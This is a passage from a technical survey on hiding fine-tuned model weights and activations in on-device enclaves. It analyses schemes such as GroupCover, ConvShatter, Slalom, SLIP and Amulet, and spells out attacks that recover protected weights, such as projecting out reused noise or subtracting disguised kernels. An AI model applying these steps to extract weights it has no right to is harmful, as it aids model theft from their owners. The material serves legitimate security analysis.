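An attacker who knew the groups could probably recover most of what fine-tuning changed. The 32 columns of a group span a space of 32 dimensions out of 768. Mixing them with an invertible matrix does not change this space, so each original column still lies in it. The attacker can take the public version p of a secret column w and find the closest point to it in the group's space, ŵ. Let Q stand for the projection onto that space, which leaves w where it is. The error is then

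w − ŵ = Qw − Qp = Q(w − p).

The attacker therefore misses only the part of the fine-tuning change, w − p, that lies within the group's own 32 dimensions. If the change were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the missed part would make up about 4% of its squared length. Real changes are less even, and the share could be larger if fine-tuning mostly moves columns towards or away from others in their group.

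The attacker also has to sort the shuffled columns into groups. A released column should lie close to the space spanned by the public columns of its own group, so the attacker can test a group by measuring the angle between the column and that space. If the columns and their changes are unrelated, the angle would be about 2 degrees for the right group and 78 degrees for a wrong one. Clustered columns resemble one another more, which would make the test less clear, but the difference between the angles is large enough to tolerate considerable error.

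Larger groups hide more of the change but also give the enclave more work. The hidden share of the change is g/n, and so is the enclave's share of the layer's work in the table above. Hiding half of the change from this attacker would therefore mean doing half of the layer's work in the enclave. Small hidden shares may not protect much, since ArrowRevelio still recovered a close copy despite a rank-64 mask, which hides 64 of 768 dimensions in a similar way.

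Refreshing the key would have a different effect on covering than on low-rank masks. If the groups stay the same, every view of a group spans the same space, so an attacker learns nothing more about the columns inside it from further views. But the attacker could compare views to work out which columns are grouped together. For a square matrix with independent columns, the attacker can write each column of one view as a combination of the columns of another, and only columns from the same group get nonzero coefficients.

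Forming new groups at each refresh would remove this clue but create another risk. If a group in one view and a group in another share exactly one original column, the spaces they span normally intersect only along that column. An attacker who has identified both groups could then find that column's exact direction, even without a public model. With random groups of 32 among 768 columns, two groups from different views share 1.3 columns on average, so such pairs would be common.

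GroupCover with fixed groups might therefore better protect a model trained from scratch, because the attacker could learn each group's space but would have no public columns to project onto it.

The papers on ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse do not test these attacks on GroupCover, and the projection attack has not been tested on it either. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists GroupCover as a countermeasure against attackers who use a public pretrained model. The published results support this for attackers who match columns one by one, but not yet for those who look for whole groups.

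### ConvShatter

ConvShatter, Zheng and colleagues' own design, splits each convolution kernel into a part of its own and a part that it shares with the other kernels:

1. Put the input channels of a layer into a secret order, the same for all its kernels.
2. Generate some random kernels. Choose a few as helpers and use the rest as decoys.
3. Add up the helpers with secret coefficients and subtract the total from every original kernel.
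4. Release the altered kernels, the helpers and the decoys.

The GPU computes the output of every released kernel. The enclave combines the helpers' outputs using the secret coefficients and adds the result to each altered kernel's output. It computes this combination only once per layer, which helps explain why ConvShatter ran faster than GroupCover in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

The ConvShatter paper first describes a more general form, in which each kernel has its own coefficients and the helpers are combinations of the original kernels, so the originals would partly cover one another. To save computation, the paper then gives all the kernels in a layer the same coefficients. Its published algorithm also makes the helpers from random numbers, so every altered kernel in a layer differs from its original by the same secret vector. ConvShatter is therefore a very simple added mask and not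 covering in the strict sense.

An attacker can cancel such a mask by subtracting one altered kernel from another. Suppose the secret vector is (3, −1, 4) and the kernels are the first two columns of the earlier example. Their altered versions are (5, 3, −2) and (−2, 8, −6). Subtracting the second from the first gives (7, −5, 4), which is also the difference between the original kernels.

The attacker could compare these differences with those in the public model. The secret channel order makes the comparison harder but does not prevent it, because reordering the entries of all kernels in the same way leaves the angles between the differences unchanged. Decoys and any reordering of the kernels would make it harder still. Zheng and colleagues do not report testing such an attack.

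In their experiments, attacks on ConvShatter reached an average of 0.56 times the black-box accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the surrogates stayed below the black-box level for every number of queries from 500 to 30,000. As before, a ratio below 1 means no more protection than a ratio of 1.

Zheng and colleagues also report that obfuscating 25% to 33% of the layers usually brings an attack close to guessing. This conflicts with Zhang, Gong and colleagues' attack on Soter, which did well with a fifth of the layers hidden. An attacker who replaced ConvShatter's altered layers with public ones would probably also do much better than guessing. ConvShatter works only on convolutions, and Zheng and colleagues leave transformers' attention blocks to future work.

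### Mixing pairs of columns and rows

After breaking the earlier schemes with Collapse, Zhou and colleagues added two mixing operations to the four they had already identified. The first one mixes columns in pairs. For a pair w₁ and w₂ and secret numbers α and β, the enclave releases

c₁ = w₁ + βw₂ and c₂ = αw₁ + (1 + αβ)w₂.

These coefficients always allow exact recovery:

w₁ = (1 + αβ)c₁ − βc₂ and w₂ = c₂ − αc₁.

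With α = 2 and β = 1, the first two columns of the example become (9, 9, 0) and (19, 25, −2). For X = (1, 2, 1), the GPU returns 27 and 67, and the enclave computes 3 × 27 − 67 = 14 and 67 − 2 × 27 = 13. The enclave does at most two multiplications per output number, or 1,536 per token for a matrix with 768 columns. This is a sixteenth as many as GroupCover requires with groups of 32.

Mixing only pairs of columns would be weak protection. The first released column is 0.23 and 0.26 away from the public versions of its two originals but 0.90 from the third public column. For the second released column, the same distances are 0.34, 0.17 and 0.89. An attacker could use these distances to identify the pair and then estimate the coefficients.

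The second operation therefore mixes the rows as well. Let M_W be the matrix that mixes pairs of columns and M_X a separate matrix that does the same on the input side. The enclave sends the GPU a mixed input XM_X and the weights M_X⁻¹WM_W. The input mixing then cancels out in the product:

(XM_X)(M_X⁻¹WM_W) = XWM_W.

The enclave only has to undo M_W. Each released weight is a combination of up to four original weights, from two rows and two columns. Mixing the rows changes the entries within every column, so the columns no longer resemble their public versions. Collapse's rank test also relies on columns from different views spanning the same space, and they stop doing so if the enclave uses a new M_X at each refresh.

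The full scheme adds the low-rank mask L and the sparse mask S from before:

W' = M_X⁻¹(W + L + S)M_W.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any short sequence of the old and new operations reduces to this form. Their proof also shows that two rounds of pair mixing combine up to four columns. With different pairs in each round, five rounds could combine 32 columns with about ten multiplications per output number, whereas GroupCover needs 32. However, their experiments use only pairs.

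### Results for the extended scheme

Zhou and colleagues attacked the extended scheme with Collapse, using the same settings as for the older schemes. They report results for nine of the ten earlier combinations of model and task. The table compares these results with the black-box and white-box baselines.

| Model and task | Black-box | Extended scheme | White-box | Ratio to black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
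| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 53.40% | 90.44% | 0.78 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 35.86% | 84.67% | 0.78 |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20% | 59.97% | 93.16% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41% | 66.99% | 84.38% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11% | 70.75% | 91.99% | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 66.94% | 94.14% | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36% | 74.74% | 91.41% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58% | 67.48% | 93.75% | 1.00 |
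| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53% | 63.96% | 96.68% | 0.92 |

The ratio averaged 1.00, compared with 1.46 for the strongest earlier scheme in the same nine cases. Counting every ratio below 1 as exactly 1 raises the average to 1.06.

The highest ratio, 1.31, corresponds to more than a third of the gap between black-box and white-box accuracy. The disguised weights could have leaked something, but the black-box baseline may also have been unusually low. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so the black-box surrogate's 51.17% was barely better than guessing, and the other two language models reached 58.20% and 69.53% on the same task. Repeated runs would help distinguish these explanations.

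The main objection to these results is that Collapse has no step for undoing pair mixing or row mixing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, do not claim general security, and leave attacks on M_X and M_W to future work. ArrowCloak had looked similarly safe until researchers designed attacks to remove its mask. When a design reuses a small amount of secret information, Liu and colleagues recommend testing it with attacks that try to estimate or remove that information.

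In the extended scheme, pair mixing a 768 × 768 matrix with α and β uses 768 secret numbers on each side, or 1,536 in total, besides the masks and the choice of pairs. The GPU holds 589,824 disguised weights that depend on these numbers, and the public model gives the attacker a close estimate of the original weights. Together, these provide far more information than is needed to determine the 1,536 numbers.

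Finding the pairs on both sides at once is harder. An attacker who had undone the row mixing would again see columns that, apart from the masks, lie close to combinations of two public columns, and could identify those pairs by direction. It is still an open question whether there is a practical way to undo the row mixing first.

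## Hiding the activations, and what happens when noise is reused

The enclave has to mask the activations as well as disguise the weights, because the GPU needs both to do the multiplication. If the enclave sends out the true activations, the device's owner can calculate the original weights from the GPU's inputs and outputs without breaking the disguise. Masks used only once hide the activations completely, but preparing them takes as much arithmetic as the layers themselves. Storing a few masks and recombining them is about 50 times faster, but an attacker can learn the pattern and remove the masks.

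### Solving for the weights

Take a layer Y = XW with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix has the columns (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The owner doesn't know these numbers but sees two inputs and the correct outputs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 5) |
| (2, 1) | (5, 1) |

If the first column is (a, b), the first number in each output gives an equation:

a + 2b = 4 and 2a + b = 5.

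The only solution is a = 2 and b = 1. The second numbers give the second column in the same way.

Each token gives one equation per column, so the owner needs at least 4,096 tokens, or a few thousand words, for a layer with 4,096 inputs. How well the weights are disguised makes no difference, because the equations do not involve the disguised weights.

In practice, the enclave removes the disguise internally and applies a non-linear step before it sends anything out, so the owner sees the next layer's input instead of Y. That input may be just as useful to the owner. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst case, in which the non-linear step changes nothing or the owner can reverse it. A ReLU, for example, would leave all four outputs in the table unchanged because they are positive. When it replaces a negative output with zero, the owner can skip that equation and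 collect another.

### One-time masks

The usual remedy comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), in which a cloud server runs a model on a user's private data and an enclave on the server hides that data from the server's operator. Slalom was not designed to hide the weights, but the same method can stop a device's owner from solving for them.

The method is a one-time pad, a set of random numbers that the enclave adds to a message and never uses again:

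1. Before the input arrives, the enclave chooses a random mask M of the same shape as X, computes MW and stores the result.
2. It sends X + M to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (X + M)W, which equals XW + MW.
4. The enclave subtracts MW and discards the mask.

In a design that also disguises the weights, W' replaces W, and the enclave removes the disguise after subtracting the mask's effect.

Slalom rounds all values to integers and computes modulo a prime p, here 2²⁴ − 3. If each entry of M is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to p − 1, so is each entry of X + M, whatever X is. Ordinary addition of random numbers would not hide X completely, because a very large sum would suggest a large entry in X. The rounding lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% in the networks tested.

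If the small layer above uses p = 11, with input (1, 2) and mask (5, 10), the GPU receives (6, 1), because 12 wraps around to 1. It returns (2, 8). The enclave has already computed the mask's effect, (9, 3), and subtracting this gives (−7, 5), which wraps around to the correct output, (4, 5).

The enclave can regenerate the masks from a secret seed, so it only has to store their effects. Slalom encrypts these effects and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk. This saves enclave memory, but the enclave has to load them quickly during use. On a desktop computer with an early SGX enclave, Slalom ran the image network VGG16 at 13 times the speed of the enclave alone, and a variant of MobileNet, a network for small devices, at 5 times the speed. These figures exclude the time spent preparing masks. Tramèr and Boneh recommend the method for systems that receive data irregularly and can prepare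 masks in between.

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) uses one-time masks to guard against model theft. The trusted side can be an enclave or a cloud server. *SLIP* uses singular value decomposition to split a weight matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest. The trusted side keeps the few strongest components of selected matrices, and the device gets everything else. Without masks, the device's owner could solve for the whole matrix and subtract the components on the device to get the secret ones.

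The secret part can be small. In three language models, removing fewer than ten components from certain layers of a single block raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from around 10 to several thousand. Refael and colleagues also tried to repair one of the models, Phi-2, by fine-tuning the exposed part on public data, but this failed when the device held between 92% and 97.5% of the model.

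The attacker in that test had no public base model. The exposed matrix is the original minus a low-rank matrix, so SLIP protects weights in much the same way as a low-rank mask without shuffling. If the secret model were a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker could take the strongest components of the public matrix and add them to the exposed part. This would probably restore most of the model, even if the activations were perfectly masked.

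### Fresh noise and stored noise

One-time masks have the same drawback as dense masks on the weights, because computing MW takes as many multiplications as computing XW. Preparing masks in advance moves this work earlier but does not reduce it.

Saini and colleagues describe a shortcut. At start-up, the enclave chooses K noise vectors n₁ to n_K and computes the effect nᵢW of each. For every new input, it picks random coefficients and combines the stored vectors into a mask:

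m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K.

Because the layer is linear, the same combination of the stored effects gives mW. The enclave no longer has to multiply anything by W.

Saini and colleagues measured the savings on LLaMA-3 8B, protected as in TransLinkGuard, with noise on the input to one large matrix in each layer.

| | Fresh noise | Stored noise, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave memory per layer | About 224 MB | About 0.7 MB |
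| Time per layer to find the noise's effect on one token | Over 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, batch of eight | 0.5 | 18.6 |

The enclave program used a single processor thread, so a multithreaded version would probably narrow the gap. Fresh noise is harder to use with larger models. In the 405-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.1, the matrix is about 3.25 GB, and computing the noise's effect takes almost a second per layer.

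An enclave could instead prepare one-time masks while the device is idle, as Slalom does. For LLaMA-3 8B, this would take about 2.2 seconds per token, so eight hours overnight would cover about 13,000 tokens. Storing the masks' effects would take about half a megabyte per token, or nearly 7 GB for all of them. This might be acceptable for a personal assistant that answers a few questions a day, but not for a machine in constant use.

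Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could compute the effects and send them to the device in batches. The device would then need a network connection and, for this model, would have to download the same half megabyte per token.

### Removing stored noise

The attack that Saini and colleagues published in February 2026 exploits the same weakness as the attacks on low-rank masks. The masks all lie in one K-dimensional subspace, however random the coefficients are, and an attacker can learn that subspace and remove it. For LLaMA-3 8B, the subspace has 10 dimensions out of 14,336.

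The simplest case has three dimensions and one stored noise vector, (1, 2, 3). As in TransLinkGuard, the enclave adds the mask and then puts the features into a secret order. Here it moves the second feature to first place, the third to second place and the first to third place. Every mask is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so after shuffling it is a multiple of (2, 3, 1). The attacker knows none of these numbers and proceeds as follows:

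1. Give the enclave the input (0, 0, 0). The result is pure noise, for example (4, 6, 2). All the noise must therefore be a multiple of (2, 3, 1).
2. Build a filter that cancels such multiples. Their first number is always twice the third, and their second is always three times the third, so the filter turns (x, y, z) into (x − 2z, y − 3z). Any noise becomes (0, 0).
3. Give the enclave the input (1, 0, 0). Suppose the result is (10, 15, 6), which the filter turns into (−2, −3).
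4. Compare this with what the filter does to a 1 in each possible place. It turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0), (0, 1, 0) into (0, 1), and (0, 0, 1) into (−2, −3). The first feature has therefore moved to third place.

The filter projects every vector along the noise direction onto a plane. This removes one of the three dimensions, and the other two are enough to identify the feature's new place.

The full attack uses slightly more than K zero inputs to learn the noise and then one input per feature to find the order. This comes to 14,346 queries for a layer of LLaMA-3 8B. The attacker can then unshuffle the matrix and repeat the method to find the secret order in each later layer.

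In the experiments, the attack worked every time it had at least K noise samples, and never with fewer. Saini and colleagues recovered a layer's secret order in about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

Unlike matching columns or rows by direction, this attack does not use a public model, so it would also work on a model that a company trained from scratch.

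The attack took about 100.7 minutes per layer in a simulation of the masking protocol with vectors of 53,248 features, the size that the 405-billion-parameter model uses. Attacking a hundred such layers in turn would take about a week with the same single-threaded program, and Saini and colleagues point out that the calculations are easy to spread over many processors. Size alone would therefore not protect a large model, although the simulation doesn't cover the practical problems of attacking a running system.

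### What the attack depends on

An ordinary prompt would not produce an input of all zeros or one with a single 1, so to submit such inputs the owner has to alter the GPU's results before they enter the enclave. An honest-but-curious attacker would not do that. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave might check for suspicious inputs and slow down or end the session, but they did not test this defence.

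Blocking specially chosen inputs would probably not help much, because the device's owner should be able to get the same information from ordinary ones. In TransLinkGuard, the owner can see the features because the GPU computes them before the enclave masks them. Running the same prompt twice produces the same features with two different masks, and subtracting one masked version from the other leaves only noise. The owner can also combine many ordinary inputs into the equivalent of (1, 0, 0, …) and combine their masked versions in the same way. This should take roughly as many tokens as there are features, provided the inputs vary enough. Saini and colleagues tested only the attack with specially chosen inputs.

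They also tried two ways to strengthen the noise. Increasing K made the attack take proportionally longer, but it still succeeded every time. Drawing each mask from a random subset of the stored vectors made the attacker need more samples, but the masks still lay in the same subspace. Keeping K secret would not help either, because the attacker can count the independent directions among the noise samples, and this number stops growing when it reaches K.

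Memory also limits K. For LLaMA-3 8B, a 128 MB enclave can store at most about 56 vectors per layer. With more memory, computing time would become the limit, because at a K of about 3,200, combining the stored vectors would take as many multiplications as computing the effect of fresh noise.

Regularly replacing the stored vectors would not fix the shortcut. K stored vectors can safely mask at most K inputs, because any further mask is a combination of the earlier ones. Preparing them takes K multiplications by the weight matrix, the same number as K fresh masks would take, so the enclave saves work only if it masks more than K inputs with them, which is unsafe.

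It is less certain which published systems have this weakness. Saini and colleagues say that Soter, TSQP and Tempo explicitly use a fixed set of stored secrets, though Soter and TSQP use theirs to check the GPU's work, not to hide activations. Saini and colleagues argue that others, including TransLinkGuard and ShadowNet, would need stored noise to run large models efficiently. They attacked their own simulation of TransLinkGuard, which used stored noise, so the result applies to any implementation that does the same. A version with one-time masks would resist the attack but need far more computation.

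ShadowNet masks both the inputs and the outputs of the layers it sends to the GPU, so according to Sun and colleagues, the device's owner sees only the input to the first layer and the output of the last. But if an implementation reused a small set of K noise vectors, the owner could run the same input repeatedly and subtract the masked activations from one another to learn the noise. Projecting out that noise would then reveal the activations in all but K dimensions.

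A system can safely compute the effects of its masks in advance if it uses each mask only once, as Slalom does. SLIP is safe on the same condition. Refael and colleagues note that this preparation takes a lot of computation and requires the trusted side to keep the large matrices it has handed over to the device. This is easier for a cloud server than for a phone's enclave.

### Checking the GPU's answers

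An owner who can alter the GPU's results can corrupt the model's output as well as look for secrets. Shen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who breaks into a self-driving car and changes its obstacle detector so that the car gets wrong navigation instructions. The enclave therefore needs a way to check the GPU's results without repeating the whole calculation.

Slalom uses a test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave chooses a secret random vector s and computes Ws once, in advance. When the GPU returns Y, the enclave checks whether

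Ys = X(Ws).

If Y equals XW, the two sides always agree. For the small layer above, let s be (3, 5), which makes Ws equal to (1, 18). The input (1, 2) gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 18 = 37, and the correct output (4, 5) gives 4 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 37. If the owner changes the output to (4, 6), the second sum becomes 42 and the enclave detects the error. The enclave would not detect a change of (5, −3) to the correct output, because 5 × 3 − 3 × 5 = 0, but the owner would have to know s to choose that change.

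The test takes one multiplication for each number in the input and output. With 4,096 of each, that is 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the layer. If the enclave masks the input, it can apply the same test to the masked values.

The enclave can repeat the test with several secret vectors. Jain and colleagues prove that for L layers and k vectors per layer, the chance of accepting a wrong final answer is at most

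L / pᵏ,

where p is the prime used for the arithmetic. For 32 linear layers, two vectors and p = 2³¹ − 1, this is less than one in 10¹⁷. Slalom draws its two vectors from a smaller range of numbers, and the owner's chance of fooling it in a 50-layer network is less than one in 22 billion.

Unlike a mask, the vector s is safe to reuse because it never leaves the enclave and the owner learns only whether an answer passed. Tramèr and Boneh show that the chance that a wrong answer ever passes grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. When the enclave checked results but did not hide the inputs, this method ran VGG16 up to 20.3 times as fast as running it entirely in the enclave.

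Soter and TSQP check the GPU with hidden test inputs instead. The enclave mixes inputs whose correct outputs it already knows with the real activations, and a wrong output for any of these tests reveals tampering. Shen and colleagues, who developed Soter, recognised that an attacker would soon notice a fixed set of tests. Computing the correct output for a completely new test would be too slow, because a linear operation can take up to 30 times as long on the CPU as on the GPU.

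Soter solves this by preparing ten random inputs for each layer and storing their outputs. For each check, the enclave picks some of these inputs at random and combines them with random coefficients. The same combination of the stored outputs gives the correct answer. In Soter's tests on six networks, the checks took about a tenth of the total running time. The checks detected all 10,000 random changes to the weights on the GPU, 99.9% of them with fewer than ten test inputs, and raised no false alarms.

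The attackers in that experiment did not try to tell the tests apart from real activations. Shen and colleagues did check whether the test inputs looked unusual, and found that the distances between them followed the same kind of bell curve as those between normal inputs. But these distances don't show that every test input is a combination of the same ten vectors. Real activations vary in many more directions, so an attacker who compares traffic from many separate runs can find the small subspace that keeps recurring. Anything in that subspace is probably a test, so the attacker can answer it correctly and alter everything else.

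In simulations, Saini and colleagues identified the tests reliably once they had observed enough traffic, even when the enclave combined only a random subset of the stored inputs each time. But the simulated activations came from a normal distribution. Real activations tend to share some directions of their own, which could make the tests harder to separate and lower the success rate.

Freivalds' test avoids this problem because the enclave applies it to the real results and sends the GPU no test inputs. With two secret vectors, the test also takes a fifth as many multiplications as combining ten stored inputs and their outputs.

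## What a proof of security would have to show

Freivalds' test has a proven limit on how often a cheating owner can succeed, even with a method nobody has thought of yet. One-time masks have a similar proof for activations. Most schemes that disguise weights are supported only by experiments, and new attacks have repeatedly overturned the results. The ArrowCloak, Amulet and SLIM papers claim stronger guarantees, but ArrowCloak's argument runs in the wrong direction, Amulet's proof overlooks a pattern in numbers the GPU receives, and SLIM's guarantees appear to rest on experiments.

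### Three kinds of claim

A developer who calls a scheme secure could be making any of these claims:

- The attacks that researchers tried did not work. The evidence for TransLinkGuard, LoRO and Zhou and colleagues' extended scheme is of this sort, and it does not cover other attacks.
- Breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. If they are right, this covers every attack that anyone could realistically run.
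- What the attacker sees is statistically independent of the secret, so even unlimited computing power would not help. Slalom's one-time masks hide activations in this sense, which is called information-theoretic.

*SpliTEE* (2026), which describes a way to hide users' prompts from a cloud provider, similarly distinguishes between ad hoc protection that is open to algebraic attacks and protection that is provable if the underlying cipher is secure.

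A proof also needs an exact definition of a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues define it through a game in which the attacker gets a fixed number of views and a fixed amount of labelled data, and can use any method whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker wins by building a surrogate that meets the paper's five-point rule for a successful theft.

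On an easy task, an attacker might win this game with queries alone, however well the weights are disguised. It would therefore be better to prove that anything an attacker can achieve with the disguised weights, another attacker could achieve with only queries.

### How long the key has to be

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much uncertainty as the message:

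H(K) ≥ H(M).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice among N equally likely options has an entropy of log₂ N. The condition is needed because an attacker could try every key on an encrypted message. Each key gives at most one possible message, so if there are fewer keys than messages, some messages never appear and the attacker can rule them out.

Here the message is the weight matrix, and the key is a secret order of its 768 columns, about 6,260 bits (log₂(768!)). A 768 × 768 matrix at 16 bits per weight holds about 9.4 million bits, roughly 1,500 times as many. The attacker's uncertainty is smaller than that, because the public base model gives a good estimate of each weight. But even a tenth of a bit of uncertainty per weight would total about 59,000 bits, over nine times the size of the key.

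The other disguises also have short keys. The table counts 32 bits for each secret number, except in the dense mask, where it counts 16 bits to match the weights.

| Disguise of a 768 × 768 matrix | What the key contains | Key size in bits | Share of the matrix's 9.4 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | An order of 768 columns | 6,260 | 0.07% |
| ArrowCloak | 2,304 numbers and an order | 80,000 | 0.8% |
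| GroupCover, groups of 32 | 24,576 numbers and an order | 793,000 | 8.4% |
| Dense mask | 589,824 numbers | 9.4 million | 100% |

If the enclave removes the disguise itself, a key long enough for perfect secrecy makes recovery slow. The disguised weights and the numbers used in recovery together determine W, so Shannon's condition requires about as many of those numbers as there are weights. Recovery in these schemes is linear and uses each number for every token, usually in one multiplication, so the enclave would do about as much work as computing the layer takes.

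Ordinary encryption uses much shorter keys. A 256-bit key can protect gigabytes of data, although an attacker with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and recognise the one that gives a sensible result. The cipher uses many non-linear steps to stretch the key into a long stream of numbers, and there is no known practical way to distinguish these from random numbers.

An enclave could use such a stream as a dense mask, computed modulo a prime. This would be as safe as the cipher, and the enclave would only have to store the short key. But unlike someone who decrypts a file before using it, the enclave has to remove the mask from the result of a multiplication. That would take as much work as the layer itself, because a stream that looks random has no obvious pattern to shorten the calculation.

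### ArrowCloak and learning with errors

Wang and colleagues defend ArrowCloak's short key by relating it to learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Oded Regev introduced it in 2005. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024), a reposted version of Regev's paper, defines it with a secret vector s of n integers modulo a prime p. The solver receives many equations of the form

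b = a · s + e (mod p),

and has to find s. The solver sees a and b but not the error e. Each vector a is uniformly random and independent of the others, and each error is an independent draw from a fixed distribution.

Without errors, this would be as easy as solving a + 2b = 4 and 2a + b = 5 for two weights. But the usual method of adding and subtracting equations also adds up the errors, until they cover the whole range from 0 to p − 1 and hide the answer. Cryptographers have proved that, for suitable parameters, solving random instances is as hard as solving the worst cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

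ArrowCloak's scaling, mixing and shuffling amount to multiplying W by a secret matrix H, so W' = WH and W = W'H⁻¹. If P is the public base model's matrix, then

P = W'H⁻¹ + (P − W).

The attacker knows P and W', which take the places of b and a. H⁻¹ is the secret, and the differences between public and private weights are the errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that recovering W is as hard as learning with errors. Their conclusion needs these premises:

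1. Writing ArrowCloak in this form shows that it is as hard to break as learning with errors is to solve.
2. The known matrix, the secret and the errors are as random as the problem requires.
3. The errors are large enough, with a standard deviation above 2√n, or about 55 for n = 768.
4. The equation covers everything the attacker sees.

The first premise reverses the direction of a security proof. A proof would turn any random instance of learning with errors into a disguised matrix and show that whoever removed the disguise could solve the instance. Wang and colleagues instead turn ArrowCloak into an equation that resembles learning with errors. At best, this shows that someone who could solve learning with errors could break ArrowCloak. Easy problems can also have this form. For example, the two equations for a and b above are an instance in which every error is zero.

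The secret matrix H⁻¹ and the known matrix W' are also not uniformly random. H⁻¹ has 589,824 entries, but 2,304 numbers and a shuffle determine them all. Cryptographers have proved hardness for some non-uniform secrets, but Wang and colleagues give no such proof for H⁻¹. W' is far from uniform because its columns differ mostly along a single direction.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the errors, which are the differences between public and private weights, follow a normal distribution, and found no significant departure from one. The test does not check whether the errors are independent. They are not independent if, for example, a company fine-tunes with LoRA at rank 16, because 24,576 numbers then determine all 589,824 differences in a 768 × 768 weight matrix.

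The equation also has to hold modulo a prime, but the weights are real numbers. Wang and colleagues convert them by multiplying all four matrices by 2ᵐ and rounding. This breaks the equation, because the product of two matrices is scaled by 2ᵐ twice and the other terms only once. For instance, 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 is correct, but multiplying each number by 4 gives 2 = 2 × 2 + 1, which is false.

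Learning with errors is usually easy to solve without modular reduction. *LWE Without Modular Reduction and Improved Side-Channel Attacks Against BLISS* (Bootle, Delaplace and colleagues, 2018) shows that, under mild conditions, an attacker can solve it efficiently unless the errors are enormous compared with the known numbers. A version of ArrowCloak that did all its arithmetic modulo a prime would avoid this problem.

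The choice of m decides whether the errors pass the size threshold. Suppose the differences between public and private weights have a standard deviation of 0.001. With m = 10, the scaled standard deviation is about 1, which fails. With m = 16, it is about 66, which passes, even though the weights and the disguise are the same. In learning with errors, the size of the errors relative to p also matters. Scaling up the weights doesn't increase this relative size, because p must also be larger to hold the scaled weights.

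Finally, the equation describes only one view. In learning with errors, every new equation has a new error, but refreshing ArrowCloak's keys leaves P − W unchanged. An attacker with two views can subtract one equation from the other, which leaves

W'₁H₁⁻¹ = W'₂H₂⁻¹,

with no errors at all. Collapse and ArrowRevelio both broke ArrowCloak without solving learning with errors, so the two problems are not equally hard.

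### A mask that might have a proof

A low-rank mask could be part of a proof that runs in the right direction. Suppose the enclave computes modulo a prime and uses the mask

R = ABᵀ + S,

where A and B are random matrices with r columns and S has random numbers in a random fraction of its entries. Each column of R is then a set of equations with errors. The secret is a row of B, and the errors come from S, so most of them are zero. If this close relative of learning with errors is hard, no practical attacker can tell R from a dense random mask, and W + R hides the weights.

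Making the mask large enough is difficult. An attacker who knew A and found r error-free entries in a column could solve for the secret. With r = 400 and errors in 20% of the entries, the chance that 400 randomly chosen entries are all error-free is about one in 10³⁹. But removing this mask from a 4,096 × 4,096 layer would take about 40% as many multiplications as the layer itself, and resisting better attacks might require an even larger mask.

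### Amulet: running the whole network in disguise

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, avoid expensive recovery in the enclave by letting the masks cancel on the GPU. The GPU runs the whole network on disguised numbers, including the non-linear steps, and exchanges data with the enclave only twice per inference:

1. In advance, the enclave chooses random invertible matrices Q₀ to Qₙ for a network of n linear layers. For layer i, it releases the disguised weights Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ.
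2. For each input X, it chooses a fresh mask T and a fresh invertible matrix P, and sends P(X − T)Q₀ to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies this by the first layer's disguised weights and adds a correction that the enclave has prepared, which cancels T. The result is PXW₁Q₁.
4. In later layers, the mask on the activations cancels the one on the left of the weights:

   (PXQᵢ₋₁)(Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ) = PXWᵢQᵢ.

The result has the mask that the next layer needs. The enclave removes P and Qₙ from the final result and releases only the answer, such as the predicted category.

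A ReLU needs special treatment because it acts on each number separately, while P and Q mix the numbers together. The enclave therefore prepares two conversion matrices, M₁ and M₂. The GPU uses them to replace the mixing with a shuffle, in which each activation appears several times, multiplied by different secret positive numbers that do not change its sign. The GPU then applies the ReLU and converts the result back.

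Mao and colleagues state three theorems in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By two of the theorems, the disguised weights and activations have zero mutual information with the weights, for the first linear layer and for later ones, over any polynomial number of inferences. By the third, the numbers on the GPU at a non-linear step reveal nothing about that step's true input. They conclude that an attacker learns no more than someone who can only query the model and see its labels.

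Shannon's condition does not rule out the theorems' result for a single weight matrix, because Qᵢ₋₁ and Qᵢ together contain more numbers than Wᵢ. But the theorems assume that the masks are independent and that every invertible matrix is equally likely, and the design does not meet these assumptions.

#### Number formats and shared masks

A matrix can be drawn uniformly from all invertible matrices of its size if the entries are integers modulo a prime. Modulo 11, for example, multiplying any nonzero weight by a random nonzero key gives each number from 1 to 10 with the same probability. Real numbers have no equivalent because their range is infinite. Amulet draws the entries of its masks uniformly between −1 and 1 and uses floating-point arithmetic.

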